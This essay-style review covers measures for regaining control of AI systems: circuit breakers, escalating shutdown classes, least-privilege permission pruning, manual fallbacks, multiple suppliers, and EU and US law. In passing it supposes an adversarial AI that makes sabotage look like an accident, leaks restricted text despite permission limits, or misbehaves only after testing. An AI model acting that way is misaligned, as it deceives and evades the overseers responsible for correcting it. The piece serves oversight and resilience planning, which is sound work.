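Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposes a fuller plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. His plan treats accidents differently from cases where an AI is deliberately undermining human control. Gruetzemacher also reviewed Vermeer's paper, and Vermeer co-wrote the report on RAND's exercises, so the three works aren't independent.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers: automatic measures that disconnect systems when something goes wrong and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash. Against an AI that is working against people, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that it worked. He sorts the measures into three classes:

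| Class | What people shut down |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre or other facility |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots |
| 2 | Power and production on a large scale |

Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose power permanently. In general, he thinks people should use a class of measures when the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This rule is a sensible start, but it leaves out probability. Officials who waited until the damage had happened could be too late to prevent worse damage.

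Containment only stops the AI from acting freely. People then have to remove the threat before they restore power and networks, or the AI may start again. This could take a long time, and every day without infrastructure adds to the harm.

Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect the AI by default if the breaker fails. That is right for a sandbox but could be dangerous in aviation or on a power grid, where somebody has to take over immediately. One of his examples, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, illustrates the problem. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. But their fuel still needed cooling, and three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled the backup power.

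Responders also face the difficulty of telling whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. An adversarial AI could gain a lot by making its behavior look like an accident, since people would then expect to restart it soon. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify a loss of control.

His strongest proposals concern resilience, which he thinks is politically easier than slowing down AI development. Some would keep containment possible. For example, robots might stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from equipment people controlled, and power stations might keep a physical shutdown that no software could override.

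The other kind makes containment survivable, through reserves of food and medicine and backup sources of power. This lowers C in the notation above, so leaders can act on weaker evidence. Reserves would also help in a war or a pandemic, so they are worth having even if no AI ever goes rogue.

### Removing permissions without losing the task

Deployers can avoid having to withdraw some of an AI's scope later by granting less at the start. Since the 1970s, security engineers have recommended least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. However, it is difficult to know which permissions a task needs.

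Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest using an AI's mistakes to find out:

1. Test the AI on questions that resemble its real job.
2. For each wrong answer, list the affordances and permissions the AI would need to carry it out.
3. Remove those that the right answer doesn't need.

In their example, an intelligence agency uses an AI to help classify documents. An analyst uploads 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing and asks for a summary. The analyst is cleared only for secret material, and some lines in the notes have no classification marking. The AI could respond in four ways:

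| Response | Problem | Permission to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Mark all the unmarked lines top secret | May classify harmless information | Editing the notes |
| Mark them all unclassified and summarise them | May reveal top secret information | Editing the notes; summarising unmarked lines |
| Leave them unmarked and summarise them | May reveal top secret information | Summarising unmarked lines |
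| Suggest markings for a person to check, and leave those lines out of the summary | None | None |

The AI starts with ten permissions. Without the two listed in the table, it can't carry out any of the three wrong responses, but it can still carry out the right one. The analyst gets a summary immediately and may get a fuller one after a person checks the markings.

Pistillo and colleagues assume that the agency can enforce these limits, but this is harder than it seems because the AI still reads the whole document and writes to the analyst. A misaligned AI could put an unmarked line in the summary despite having no permission to. A stronger design would use two separate systems. One would read everything and send suggested markings only to the human reviewer, while the other would write the summary and receive only lines already marked secret or below.

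The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how much usefulness an agency would lose in practice. Somebody also has to review the suggested markings, and agencies want AI for this work because they have too many documents to review themselves. The method finds only the mistakes an AI makes in tests, so it could miss a misaligned AI that waits until after testing to misbehave.

### Refusals, practice and spare suppliers

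Least privilege helps much less when the job is enormous. An AI that decides where the world's food goes could starve a city using only the permissions its work requires. Deployers then have to split up the job or refuse to give it to an AI.

Stix and colleagues would refuse to give AI direct control of nuclear weapons. Another reasonable rule is to refuse any deployment where nobody can explain how the work would get done if the AI were withdrawn. An AI that schedules one port would usually be acceptable under this rule, because the port's staff could go back to their old methods. An AI that ran the world's logistics would not be acceptable today.

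A fallback also has to work when people need it. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, crews restored power within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand, which they still knew how to do. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because satellite navigation might fail. The FAA has kept some of its old radio beacons so that aircraft can land without GPS.

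Separate suppliers can provide another fallback, provided that they have spare capacity. If k suppliers each handle an equal share of the work and one has to stop, each of the others must increase its output by:

1 / (k − 1)

If one of two equal suppliers stops, the other has to double its output. With five suppliers, each of the remaining four needs to produce 25% more, and with ten, each of the remaining nine needs to produce about 11% more. Companies are far more likely to keep enough spare capacity to raise output by 11% than to double it. The suppliers also need different AI models, or the fault that stops one could stop them all.

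### How much usefulness would this cost?

Suppose an AI saves a country $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, by running its freight. Running freight by hand one day a month would give up $1.2 billion of that. If using five suppliers instead of one gave up another 5% of the savings, or about $1.8 billion, the total would be about $3 billion a year, or 8% of the savings.

Without preparation, a withdrawal takes 90 days and costs $2 billion a day, or $180 billion. With it, people need 15 days at $1 billion a day, or $15 billion. The preparation therefore saves $165 billion if the country ever has to withdraw the AI, and it pays for itself if the chance of this is more than about 1.8% a year. (All of these numbers are invented.)

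The case for preparing to take back control looks strong for systems that people can't do without, weaker for aviation, where people can stop flying, and very weak for a sandbox. Practicing manual control can also be dangerous. If an AI air traffic controller prevented more collisions than people did, a day of manual control would put passengers at extra risk, so human controllers should do most of their training in simulators and take over real traffic when it is light.

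The freight company would pay most of the $3 billion, but other people would bear most of the $165 billion in losses. Few companies are therefore likely to prepare this thoroughly unless the law requires it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating and water supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The EU has postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

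Once the rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and design the AI so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to halt it in a "safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Companies that use the AI must assign trained people to oversee it.

The requirement for a safe state is valuable because it covers more than switching the AI off. But even if a grid AI halts safely, the utility may not have enough staff to run the grid for the next month. The Act's list of infrastructure also leaves out food distribution. A separate EU directive on critical entities covers large food distributors, and requires the companies that governments designate to plan how they would resume essential services after an incident.

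The United States did not require developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Federal guidance on AI in critical infrastructure is mostly voluntary. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners published principles for using AI in the equipment that runs plants and grids. The agencies advise operators to keep people in charge of safety decisions and to make sure the AI can fail safely.

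Binding rules that aren't specific to AI require US grid operators to be able to move to a backup within two hours of losing their main control centre, and to test this every year. This is close to the practised fallback that an AI-run grid would need. However, the rules are mainly about losing a control centre, and a utility could run the same AI in both places, so moving to the backup might not remove a misaligned AI.
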